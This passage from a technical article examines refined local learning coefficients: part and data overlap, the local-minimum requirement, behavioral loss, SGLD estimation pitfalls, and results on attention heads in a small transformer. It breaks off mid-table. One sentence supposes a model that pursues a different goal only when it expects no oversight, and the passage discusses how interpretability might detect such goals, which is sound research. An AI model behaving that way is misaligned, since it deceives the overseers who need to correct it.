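A part can even have a higher coefficient than the whole. Take four weights and the loss

$$(u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2-v)^2.$$

If $v$ stays at 0, the loss is the fourth power of the distance from the origin. The acceptable values of the other three weights fill a ball of radius $t^{1/4}$, whose volume is proportional to $t^{3/4}$, so their coefficient is 3/4. If $v$ also varies, it can compensate for any small change in the other three, and the coefficient for all four weights is only 1/2. The coefficient for the three weights is 150% of the coefficient for all four, so it can't be read as their share of the total.

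We can also define a part's share as the amount the coefficient falls when that part is frozen. Each weight in $(u+v)^2$ then has a share of zero, because freezing either one leaves the coefficient at 1/2. For $(uv)^2$, freezing either weight reduces the coefficient from 1/2 to 0, so each weight's share is the entire coefficient.

Data-refined values overlap too. If two kinds of maze depend on the same single weight, the coefficient can be 1/2 on each kind and 1/2 on both together. If a mouse used the same route planning in every maze, the coefficient for each kind of maze would include that planning.

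How much this matters in a real network depends on how strongly its parts are coupled. Ji and colleagues measured the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on a task of completing nested brackets. The joint estimate for the eight heads was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. They also prove that for a quadratic loss the joint estimate can never exceed the sum. Disabling all eight heads together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from disabling each one, because the remaining heads compensated when only one was disabled. The coefficients showed only a slight overlap, so the small gap between the estimates does not mean that the heads work almost independently.

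A coefficient also doesn't measure how much a part contributes to the output. Ji and colleagues consider a model whose average output is $s\theta$, where $s$ is a fixed scale and the trained weight is $\theta=1$. The coefficient is 1/2 for any positive $s$, but the effect of setting $\theta$ to 0 grows as $s^2$, so it can be arbitrarily small or large. Refined coefficients alone therefore don't define the "share of complexity spent on a behaviour". Defining it would also require a rule for dividing up what the parts have in common, and different rules would give different shares.

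### The trained network must be at a minimum

The definition requires a neighbourhood $B$ in which $v^*$ has the lowest loss. Refining by weight causes no trouble here, because a network at a local minimum over all its weights is also at a minimum over any subset of them. Changing the data can easily break the condition. Suppose the training data contain two kinds of input in proportions $p$ and $1-p$, with average losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. At a minimum of the training loss,

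$$p\,\nabla\ell_1(w^*)+(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_2(w^*)=0.$$

The slopes $\nabla\ell_1$ and $\nabla\ell_2$ can cancel without either being zero. A small change to the weights would then improve the network on one kind of input and worsen it on the other, so the network is not at a minimum for either kind alone. This doesn't happen if the network already does as well as possible on every input.

If $q'$ contains inputs that never appeared in training, nothing has pushed the slope there towards zero. The condition is most likely to fail on conflict data, which researchers choose precisely because the network may do something other than what its designers intended. In the linear model, let the directions of the corner and the cheese be independent, and let the right answer be the direction of the cheese. The loss is then

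$$a^2+(b-1)^2.$$

At the corner-seeker's weights, $a=1$ and $b=0$, the loss is 2. Reducing $a$ or increasing $b$ slightly would lower it, so there is no suitable neighbourhood $B$ and the data-refined LLC is undefined.

Without the requirement that the network be at a local minimum, the measure is uninformative wherever the loss has a slope. There, the weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the network's own loss form a thin slab whose thickness, and so its volume, is proportional to $t$. This makes the exponent 1 whatever the network has learned and however many weights it has. Estimates made at such a point can also be negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check whether a network is at a local minimum, and that networks partway through training probably aren't.

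### Scoring a network against its own outputs

One repair is to replace the correct answers with the network's own. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced this into singular learning theory as the behavioral loss. For a trained network $f_{w^*}$ and $n$ inputs, it is

$$L_B(w)=\frac1n\sum_{x}\lVert f_w(x)-f_{w^*}(x)\rVert^2.$$

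This loss can't be negative, and it is zero at $w^*$, so $w^*$ is a minimum by construction, whatever inputs the researcher chooses.

Bushnaq and colleagues also made the change because two networks can have the same average loss while doing different things, and a count of the ways to implement one function should not include other functions. Suppose a model has one weight, an angle $w$, and outputs the point $(\cos w,\sin w)$ on a circle, but the target is the centre. Every angle has the same loss, so the ordinary LLC is 0. The output still changes with the angle. Measured from the output at $w=0$, the behavioral loss is $2-2\cos w$, or about $w^2$ near zero, which gives a coefficient of 1/2.

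For networks that output probabilities, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of squared distance. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Ji and colleagues use it in this way for Pythia-1B:

$$K(w)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y p_{w^*}(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_{w^*}(y\mid x)}{p_w(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is a passage and $y$ a possible next token, roughly a word or part of a word. The formula needs inputs but no correct answers. Applied to an agent, with $x$ as a situation and $y$ as an action, it would need no reward either.

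When a network is scored against its own outputs, the coefficient describes what the network does, whether or not anyone intended it. On conflict data in the linear model, the corner-seeker then has the loss $(a-1)^2+b^2$, and the cheese-seeker has the loss $a^2+(b-1)^2$. Both coefficients are now well defined and equal to 1. They should be equal because the two goals have the same form in this model.

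Ji and colleagues prove that the coefficient for a subset of weights $V$ is half the number of independent ways in which small changes to $V$ can alter the outputs, provided that number is the same at every setting near the trained one. Without this condition, the formula can fail. For example, if the loss is $(v+u^2)^2$ and $v$ is frozen at 0, the derivative of $v+u^2$ with respect to $u$ is zero at the minimum but not beside it. The number is therefore 0 at the minimum and 1 nearby, and the coefficient is 1/4 rather than 0.

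The repair weakens the connection with the simplicity argument. The free energy formula uses the training loss, and if the network fits its training data imperfectly, the behavioral coefficient can differ from the one in the formula. It can even be lower, although Bushnaq and colleagues state that it is always equal or higher because keeping the same function is a stricter demand than keeping the same loss. Their claim holds for the circle but fails for a model whose output is $w^2$ and whose target is $-1$. The best weight is $w=0$, and the training loss exceeds its minimum by $2w^2+w^4$, which gives a coefficient of 1/2. The behavioral loss is $w^4$, which gives 1/4. Their argument compares only the weight settings that match exactly, but the coefficient also depends on how fast the loss rises away from those settings.

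The behavioral loss scores a network against its own outputs, so it also treats the network's mistakes as behaviour to be kept. Bushnaq and colleagues mention networks trained on modular addition that perform better when some parts are removed, perhaps because training stopped before it had removed them. They propose measuring the coefficient at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit, so that it ignores differences small enough to count as noise, but they leave open how to choose the tolerance.

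In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of the region where a network behaves almost like the trained one, with an average KL divergence of at most 0.01, rather than the rate at which that volume shrinks. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of drawing a network this similar from the distribution of starting weights is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This volume includes the constant factor that the LLC leaves out, which might help in comparing two goals with equal coefficients. It also depends on the chosen tolerance and the distribution of starting weights.

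Researchers can also score a network against a different model. Wang and colleagues used a one-layer transformer as the reference $M$ for a two-layer one, with the loss

$$\ell(w;M)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,f_w(x)\big).$$

Scoring the two-layer network against a one-layer model $M$ was meant to show how much the larger network's heads still encoded about the simple patterns that $M$ can predict. This makes the question more specific, but it doesn't put the larger network's weights back at a minimum of the loss. Its predictions generally differ from those of $M$, and a small change to its weights may bring them closer. Scoring a corner-seeking mouse against a cheese-seeking one would have the same problem as scoring it against the correct answers.

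### How the weights are divided

Rewriting the weights in new coordinates leaves the whole-model coefficient unchanged but can change the coefficients of the parts. With the loss $(u+v)^2$, the whole model has a coefficient of 1/2, but $u$ and $v$ also have 1/2 each, so the parts sum to 1. In the coordinates $s=u+v$ and $d=u-v$, the same loss is $s^2$, so $s$ has a coefficient of 1/2 and $d$ has 0, and the parts sum to the whole. In the original coordinates, varying the weights along any straight line through the minimum gives 1/2, except along the line $u=-v$, which gives 0, so even a tiny tilt away from that line changes the coefficient from 0 to 1/2.

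The choice of which weights to measure together affects the result even within a single attention head. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, a head's value matrix and output matrix affect the network only through their product. Suppose the matrices are 32 by 256 and 256 by 32, with 8,192 weights each, and the data fully determine the product. Each matrix measured alone then has a coefficient of 4,096, half its number of weights. Measured together, they have a coefficient of 7,680 rather than the sum of 8,192, because multiplying one by an invertible 32-by-32 matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so the weights can vary in 1,024 directions without affecting the network. A study that measured the matrices separately would therefore get a larger total than one that measured the head as a unit, and a study that measured whole layers would get different figures.

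The architecture defines heads and layers, but researchers have much more freedom when they choose an arbitrary set of directions in weight space. A researcher who chose the directions after examining the loss could pick flat ones to make a behaviour look simple or steep ones to make it look complex. The choice therefore needs a justification independent of the measurement. Ji and colleagues, for example, used interventions alone to identify 26 components involved in matching brackets, and only then compared them with the geometry.

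The weights relevant to a goal may not match any head or layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that searches for directions in weight space that can each be removed without effect on some inputs, and it also identifies those inputs. Wang and colleagues instead start from data that a researcher has chosen. The directions this method finds could serve as the part $V$ in a weight-refined LLC, but any errors in the search would then affect the coefficient.

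## How are the coefficients estimated, and when do the estimates mislead?

In a network with millions of weights, nobody can measure the volume of the nearly-as-good settings directly. Researchers instead sample settings near the trained one and record how much higher their loss is. The volume law makes this possible. Suppose the volume at tolerance $t$ is proportional to $t^\lambda$, and give each setting with excess loss $t$ the weight $e^{-n\beta t}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is a positive number, the inverse temperature. The average excess loss is then

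$$\frac{\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-n\beta t}\,t^{\lambda-1}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty e^{-n\beta t}\,t^{\lambda-1}\,dt}=\frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

so multiplying the average by $n\beta$ gives the coefficient.

The samples have to stay near the trained weights $w^*$, because other solutions elsewhere have their own coefficients. Lau and colleagues therefore add a pull back towards $w^*$. They sample from a distribution proportional to

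$$\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\},$$

where the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strong the pull is. The procedure has four steps.

1. Start at $w^*$.
2. Compute the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, and change the weights by
$$\Delta w=-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta.$$
Here $L_m$ is the loss on the batch, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is random noise. The first term moves the weights downhill and the second moves them back towards $w^*$.
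3. Repeat this many times, recording the loss at each step.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

This noisy form of gradient descent is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so the method can handle large networks.

For a refined estimate, Wang and colleagues make two changes. They project each step onto the chosen weights $V$, so the other weights stay fixed, and compute both the slopes and the recorded losses on the chosen data $q'$.

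### The settings

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most for accuracy. If it is too small, a chain (one run of the sampler) ends before it has spread out and the estimate is too low, while too large a step lets numerical errors build up until the estimate is too high or the computation breaks down. Researchers also discard the early part of each chain. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on networks with known coefficients, they kept only the last 10% of the steps.

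Successive recorded samples, called draws, resemble each other, so researchers often average over several independent chains. For a language model with 3.3 million weights, Lau and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 draws each.

The inverse temperature only matters through the product $n\beta$. A higher $n\beta$ keeps the samples at lower loss, so the estimate reflects the volume at a finer tolerance, roughly $1/(n\beta)$. Watanabe proved that with $\beta=1/\log n$ the estimate is correct on average in the limit of large $n$, under conditions that include sampling from a bounded region. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is then about 72,000, so an error of 0.0001 in the average loss changes the estimate by about 7. For transformers, researchers have found that the sampler behaves better at other temperatures, and they often use a much smaller $n\beta$.

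The localization strength $\gamma$ involves a similar compromise. If the pull toward $w^*$ is weak, the chain may move to a region where the loss is lower than at $w^*$, and the estimate can become negative. If the pull is strong, the samples depend more on it than on the loss. When sampling goes wrong, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps in a longer chain, though they set $\gamma$ to 100 for their own language model.

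### One weight, worked out exactly

Suppose a model has one weight, $a$, and its loss is $ka^2$. The true coefficient is 1/2 for any positive $k$. The sampled values of $a$ have a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta k+\gamma)$, so the expected estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n\beta k}{2n\beta k+\gamma}.$$

Without the pull, this is exactly 1/2. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the results are quite different:

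| Loss | Measured at | True coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | $a=0$ | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| $100a^2$ | $a=0$ | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| $a^4$ | $a=0$ | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| $(a-1)^2$ | $a=0$ | undefined | −12 |

For $a^2$, the estimate is 30/260, or about 0.12, because the pull keeps $a$ within about 0.06 of zero most of the time, where the loss has barely risen. The loss $100a^2$ rises enough over that distance to matter, and its estimate is 3,000/6,200, or about 0.48. At these settings, the estimate is almost correct for steep directions and too low for shallow ones. It is close to zero for the weight with loss $a^4$, even though the main advantage of the LLC over the rank of the Hessian is that it gives such weights their proper value.

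The estimate also depends on the units of the weights, unlike the exact coefficient. The first two rows of the table describe the same model in different units, but their estimates differ by a factor of four. Multiplying an attention head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 can also change the head's estimate without changing its behaviour.

By the same arithmetic, a data-refined estimate can be much higher on a subset of the data than on the full data, even when the exact coefficient is the same. Suppose a weight $b$ affects only 1% of the examples, so that the loss is $0.01b^2$ on the full data and $b^2$ on that 1%. The estimate is then 0.0015 on the full data and 0.12 on the subset. Wang and colleagues found higher values for some heads on code, which may likewise reflect how much more those heads matter there.

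A strong pull can also make parts of a network look more independent than they are. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, the exact coefficients of $u$ and $v$ sum to 1, twice the coefficient of the pair. The estimates sum to 0.23, only 23% more than the estimate of 0.19 for the pair. As the pull gets stronger, the estimates come to depend only on the total curvature, which is always the sum of the curvatures of the parts. A small gap between a joint estimate and the sum of separate ones, such as the 5.8% that Ji and colleagues measured for eight attention heads, may therefore be partly due to the settings.

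The last row of the table shows the most serious failure. At $a=0$ the loss $(a-1)^2$ slopes downwards towards $a=1$, so the sampler drifts that way and settles around $a=0.23$, where the loss is lower than at the start. The spread of the samples adds 0.12 to the estimate, as it does for $a^2$, but the drift subtracts about 12.25. Changing the localization strength can't fix this, since the estimate is negative for every $\gamma$. A corner-seeking mouse scored on mazes where the cheese is elsewhere could have the same problem, unless the researcher scores it against its own outputs.

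A researcher can at least see that a negative estimate is wrong. But if many of the network's other weights contribute positive amounts, the drift may lower the total without making it negative, and the result will look like an ordinary coefficient.

### Looking for a plateau

When the true coefficient is unknown, researchers can repeat the estimate with different step sizes and look for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. The table uses the one-weight model with loss $a^2$ to show what a plateau can establish. It gives the expected estimate, again with $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, using exact slopes and the last 10% of a 2,000-step chain.

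| Step size $\epsilon$ | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.006 |
| 0.000001 | 0.045 |
| 0.00001 | 0.115 |
| 0.0001 | 0.116 |
| 0.001 | 0.123 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | diverges |

The estimate stays at about 0.12 for step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.001, and a researcher could reasonably choose any step size in that range, but the true coefficient is 0.5. The plateau shows that the sampler is sampling correctly from the distribution it was given, but not that $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ were well chosen, so a careful researcher has to vary them too.

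A real network may not have a plateau at all. Sampling is stable in steep directions only if the steps are small, but exploring shallow directions takes large steps or long chains.

### Checks against known answers

The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the loss is highly degenerate. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest coefficient among the optimal weights. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with it in networks of up to 100 million weights. However, they chose the optimal weights at random, and these could have a higher coefficient than the formula gives.

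In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this uncertainty by constructing optimal weights whose exact coefficients they could calculate. They compared five samplers, running each for 50,000 steps with one chain per network. Two of the samplers, the RMSProp and Adam variants of SGLD, adapt the step size for each weight, taking smaller steps where recent slopes have been large.

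At the most degenerate solutions, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights, every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where the average error was near zero. The RMSProp and Adam variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was less clear in the smallest networks and narrower at 100 million weights than at 10 million. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp because its failures are easy to notice. If its steps are too large, the estimate jumps far above $d/2$, the highest value the true coefficient can have in a network with $d$ weights, whereas the Adam variant gets worse gradually.

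The results were different at less degenerate solutions. These tests used networks with at most about 10,000 weights because the exact coefficient is so hard to calculate at such solutions. Plain SGLD was accurate, but the RMSProp and Adam variants consistently overestimated the coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD underestimates the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions of these small networks, so all of these samplers tend to exaggerate the difference between a more and a less degenerate solution. This keeps the two in the right order but makes the size of the gap unreliable.

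Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often two estimates were in the right order. The RMSProp and Adam variants again did better over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks, and they often got the order right at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This is encouraging when only a ranking is needed, but the networks in each comparison differed at random in depth, width and the matrix they had to represent. Comparing two goals means ranking networks of the same size, whose coefficients may be much closer together.

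The settings in these tests are also very different from those used on language models. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a million examples with $\beta=1/\log n$ and $\gamma=1$, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,000. At those settings the estimate for the loss $a^2$ is 0.499997. For the language model Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=300$, which would give 0.03 for the same loss. The tests establish that SGLD can recover the coefficient of a very large degenerate model, but not that it does so with the settings used on transformers.

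For a real transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland could check only whether the estimates were consistent. They used four step sizes to estimate the weight-refined coefficient of an attention head in a four-layer model during training. RMSProp gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, which can return plausible but wrong values without warning.

No theory yet explains why the sampling works as well as it does. Existing proofs of SGLD's correctness assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can grow away from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover the practical estimator either, because the pull toward the trained weights makes distant weights unlikely without ruling them out.

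### Weak patterns in the data

A trained language model is rarely at an exact minimum of its loss, so it is surprising that its estimated coefficients are usually stable and positive. Chen and Murfet suggest, as a partial explanation, that the estimator effectively ignores patterns the model hasn't learned.

Chen and Murfet start from a table of the probability of each continuation after each context. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, splits this table into patterns, each with a strength. In a large collection of text, for example, one strong pattern links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next word "to". In the simplest case, where a phrase always has the same continuation and that continuation never follows anything else, the pattern's strength is the square root of the phrase's probability, so a phrase with a probability of one in a million gives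 a pattern with a strength of 0.001. Removing all patterns with strengths below some cutoff leaves a simplified distribution, which they call the effective true distribution.

They then compare two SGLD chains that have the same starting point and random noise, one using the full data and the other the simplified data. The weak patterns push the chains apart at each step, while the pull towards $w^*$ brings them back together. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates differ by at most about

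$$\frac{n\beta\,QA}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta B.$$

$A$ limits how much the weak patterns change the slope of the loss, and $B$ limits how much they change the loss itself. $Q$ and $M$ limit how fast the loss and its slope can change as the weights move. If the model can't easily learn the weak patterns, $A$ should be small. Chen and Murfet's case for a small $B$ is less direct and rests on a plausibility argument.

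The proof also requires $n\beta M<\gamma$, so that the pull overcomes any tendency of the loss to drive the chains apart. With the Pythia settings, $M$ must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of $M$ for large transformers, but an image classifier with 270,000 weights had a curvature of about 150 in its steepest direction. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise the limit to 120. They consider this close enough to 150 to be realistic, unless $M$ is orders of magnitude larger in transformers.

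For the loss $ka^2$, the slope changes at a rate of $2k$, so this condition requires $2n\beta k<\gamma$, which puts the estimate below 1/4. When the loss is quadratic, the theorem therefore applies only if every direction counts for less than half its true value. The theorem explains why estimates can be stable at such settings, but the strong pull that makes them stable also makes them inaccurate.

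If the argument holds for real models, a network may be near a minimum for the patterns it has learned, even if it isn't at a minimum of the full loss. The estimate would then describe the learned patterns. Chen and Murfet say they have not completely resolved the question. Their explanation also gives little reason to trust estimates on conflict data, where a network may have a steep slope because it could easily learn to do something else. For example, the loss $(a-1)^2$ has a slope of −2 at $a=0$, and its estimate was −12.

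This also means that an estimate can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a mouse seeks the cheese in one training maze in 10,000 and the corner in all the others. The parts of the network that handle the rare case might hardly affect an estimate on all the mazes. A data-refined estimate on the rare mazes could reveal them, but the researcher would have to know which mazes to choose. The same problem would be much harder to solve for a model that pursued a different goal only when it expected no oversight.

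Raising $n\beta$ lets the estimator detect weaker patterns, which Chen and Murfet compare to increasing the resolution. They note that researchers have not yet studied its effect in transformers in much depth. Until they do, a statement about the complexity of a transformer's component should include the temperature used to measure it.

### Trusting the order but not the values

Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the accuracy of their values for transformers, but they believe that if one attention head has a higher estimate than another, its true coefficient is also higher. They also compare their results with measures based on the Hessian and on disabling heads. Lau and colleagues are similarly cautious about image classifiers. They compare estimates only between networks with the same architecture and dataset, and they use the same sampler settings for each network.

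The deep linear networks support this position, but the one-weight formula shows how the estimates can rank components in the wrong order. Suppose one component has three weights, with loss $a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2$, and another has a single weight, with loss $100a^2$. Their true coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the estimates are 0.35 and 0.48, so the more complex component appears simpler. Raising $n\beta$ to 100 corrects the order, with estimates of 0.75 and 0.50.

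This kind of error could easily arise when comparing goals. Recognising cheese might depend slightly on many weights, while heading for the corner depends strongly on a few. A network that seeks cheese could then have a higher coefficient than one that heads for the corner, but receive a lower estimate.

The ordering claim is most credible for components of the same size in one network, measured on the same data with the same settings, when their estimates differ by much more than the variation between chains. It is also reasonable to follow one component through training and look for large changes in its estimate, although a change in the scale of the weights could also cause them. The claim doesn't justify saying that one head is twice as complex as another, or that a component accounts for some percentage of the whole, because ratios and percentages depend on the values themselves. An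 estimate near zero doesn't show that a component is unconstrained, as the loss $a^4$ illustrates.

To rank two goals by complexity, a researcher would need to compare agents with the same architecture at several step sizes, temperatures and localization strengths. If the order changed with the temperature, this would show that the two agents have different mixtures of steep and shallow directions, but the researcher still would not know which goal is more complex. Agents that learn from reward bring further sampling problems, since changing the weights also changes the situations they meet.

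## What have refined coefficients revealed in language models?

Most of what researchers know about refined coefficients in practice comes from one small language model. Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficients of a transformer's 16 attention heads at points throughout roughly 50,000 training steps. The model had about 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads. It had no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component of most transformers, which process each position in the text separately. It learned to predict text from the Pile, a large and varied collection that includes source code.

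The order of the estimates is about as credible as it can be, because all of this model's heads have the same number of weights and Wang and colleagues used the same sampler settings for each. The values are less reliable. The settings were $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, which in the one-weight example give a weight with loss $a^2$ an estimate of 0.12 instead of 0.5. Each estimate averages four chains of 200 draws, including the earliest ones, but at their step size of 0.001, keeping the early draws lowers the one-weight estimate by only about 2%.

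### Heads with different jobs develop differently

Wang and colleagues first classified the heads by other means, so that they could check whether the coefficients reflect what a head does. They identified some heads by which earlier token each one attends to, or takes information from. For the rest they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the data. After ablating each head, they found the 1,000 tokens in a sample of training texts whose predictions worsened most, and matched these against templates such as closing brackets and common phrases.

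| Type of head | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | Attends to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | Attends to the current token; its role is not fully understood |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | Continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | Predicts common token sequences, with or without gaps |

A multigram can be a fixed phrase such as "Associated Press", a split phrase such as "prevent … from" or "neither … nor", or a pair of matching brackets.

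They then grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves over training, using both general text and code from GitHub. In layer 1, four clustering methods agreed closely. With two groups, the methods separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. With four, they also paired the two heads that specialise in brackets and similar constructions. The other four multigram heads formed two pairs as well, but this split didn't obviously match any difference in what the heads did.

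The match was looser in layer 0. Clustering the curves into two groups put one multigram head, 0:0 (layer 0, head 0), with the previous-token and current-token heads. Clustering them into three put either this head or the current-token head in its own group, depending on the method. Head 0:0 was unusual because early in training it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text. Its separate curve may therefore reflect a real difference that its final classification misses. But with only eight curves in each layer, standard measures of cluster quality helped little, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye.

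Three further training runs provide a better test, because the groups were already fixed. The groups from the first run sorted most heads in the new runs by type. In one run, a previous-token head fell into the current-token group, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. Some runs developed only one induction head and one previous-token head, so the method worked despite modest differences in what the networks learned.

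### More memorised phrases, higher coefficients

In layer 1, heads that memorised more multigrams tended to have higher weight-refined coefficients at the end of training. Heads with higher values handled long lists of unrelated phrases, including prices, dates and expressions like "years ago". The induction heads had low values, and so did head 1:5, which closes brackets and quotation marks. Bracket patterns accounted for 98% of the tokens most affected by disabling head 1:5.

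This result roughly agrees with description length, since the rule "close the most recent open bracket" is shorter than a list of phrases, which needs a separate entry for each. The coefficient need not agree with description length, and the rough agreement here is probably the study's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to rank goals by complexity.

The evidence is still thin. Layer 1 has only six multigram heads. The count of memorised patterns comes from the 1,000 most affected tokens for each head, so it measures how varied those tokens are, and a head could have memorised many more phrases that rarely matter. A head that supports many different phrases may also matter more to the loss, which by itself could raise its estimated coefficient. The comparison with ablation below makes this explanation harder to dismiss.

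### Two induction heads and a body of code

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical weight-refined coefficients on general text, but head 1:6 had a much higher value on GitHub code. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that head 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code, such as that of syntax and variable names.

They tested this by disabling each head and examining which predictions worsened most. For head 1:6, these more often involved punctuation, special characters and other structural patterns. The results were consistent with a difference between the heads that the general-text coefficients did not show. This is the clearest example so far of data refinement separating two components that looked alike. However, the comparison relies on selected examples, and scoring how code-like the affected tokens were would have been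 a stronger test.

The code curves also suggested that the heads formed at different times, because the curve for head 1:6 peaked several thousand steps after the curve for head 1:7. Wang and colleagues checked this with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. The score falls as a model gets better at using earlier text. When one induction head is disabled, most of this improvement comes from the other, so the timing of the fall indicates when the remaining head develops. With head 1:7 disabled, the score dropped at about the time that the code coefficient of head 1:6 peaked, and disabling head 1:6 gave the corresponding result for head 1:7. This is stronger support than the selected examples because the timing comes from a separate measure of behaviour.

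An estimated coefficient also rises when a head affects more of the examples, so the result does not show that the exact coefficient of head 1:6 is higher on code. Wang and colleagues informally describe the difference as one of importance for predicting code. A data-refined estimate can help locate a specialised component without showing that the component does anything more complex. Similarly, a head used mainly in conflict mazes might have a higher estimate on those mazes whether it served a complex goal or a simple one.

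### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues also used the refined coefficients to find a mechanism they had not known about. One attention head can learn a simple pattern on its own, but they suspected that harder patterns require heads in different layers to work together. If so, heads in the earlier layers might have to give up some of the simple patterns they had already learned.

The researchers scored the network against a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler patterns. Early in training, the resulting coefficients resembled those for ordinary text, but the two began to diverge around the time the previous-token heads formed. The coefficients for the multigram heads in layer 0 then fell, while those for the layer 1 heads rose. Disabling the layer 0 heads still mainly harmed multigram predictions, so a change in their function could not easily explain the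 fall.

However, the patterns each head handled had changed. At 8,500 steps, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, those words no longer appeared among its most affected tokens, and it mostly handled the same brackets as head 1:5. Head 1:0 had replaced head 0:0 in predicting "ago" after a period of time. Head 0:0 still helped predict "ago", but only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago".

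The researchers ran a three-step test of whether the layers had begun to cooperate, using path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another.

1. Run the network with the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their average outputs, and save what head 1:5 produces.
2. Run the network again with every head intact, but substitute the saved output of head 1:5.
3. Compare the loss with that of a normal run. Any increase must come from what head 1:5 lost when the layer 0 heads were disabled.

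This procedure began to raise the loss on sentences with nested brackets at the time the coefficients had suggested. On sentences with unnested brackets, it harmed performance for part of training but had little effect by the end. Head 1:5 therefore seems to depend on layer 0 mainly when brackets are nested.

The weights provide separate evidence. A composition score measures how much a later head $h_2$ uses what an earlier head $h_1$ writes when deciding where to attend:

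$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert}.$$

The matrix $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ determines what the earlier head writes, and $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ determines where the later head attends. For the multigram heads, these scores fell early in training and then rose together as the induction heads formed. Wang and colleagues believe this was the first nested-bracket circuit found in a transformer trained on natural language.

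The coefficients helped identify which parts of the network to examine and at what points in training, but most of the evidence comes from path patching. The larger network may not be near a minimum of the loss when that loss is measured against the one-layer model, which alone could have lowered some of the coefficient estimates.

### Results that needed the whole training history

Refining by data alone revealed much less. Wang and colleagues estimated whole-network coefficients on children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts, code and several human languages. Most of the curves looked like the original curve moved up or down, but the curve for code had a different shape. The estimates for abstracts were highest in mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Wang and colleagues found this order unsurprising, but a plausible order is weak evidence that the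 coefficient measures the complexity of a subject.

Some of the curves also turned at different steps. For example, a fall that had occurred between steps 6,500 and 8,500 occurred between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on the abstracts. Wang and colleagues think a change in $n\beta$ from 23 to 30 probably caused this shift, rather than the data. A small change in the sampler can therefore look like a change in when the network learned something.

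Many of the main findings also depended on having the full training history. The researchers say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, or seen so clearly how the code estimates related to induction. This limits what the method can reveal about a finished model if nobody saved earlier versions. In the mouse example, a researcher might need to follow each part of the network from the start of training to tell a goal-related component from one used for route planning.

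### Did simpler measures do as well?

Wang and colleagues compared the refined coefficients with several measures that are more common or easier to compute. The Hessian trace adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. The Fisher trace does the same when the data come from the model's own predictions. The Hessian rank counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold.

| Measure | Calculated for each head? | Result |
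|---|---|---|
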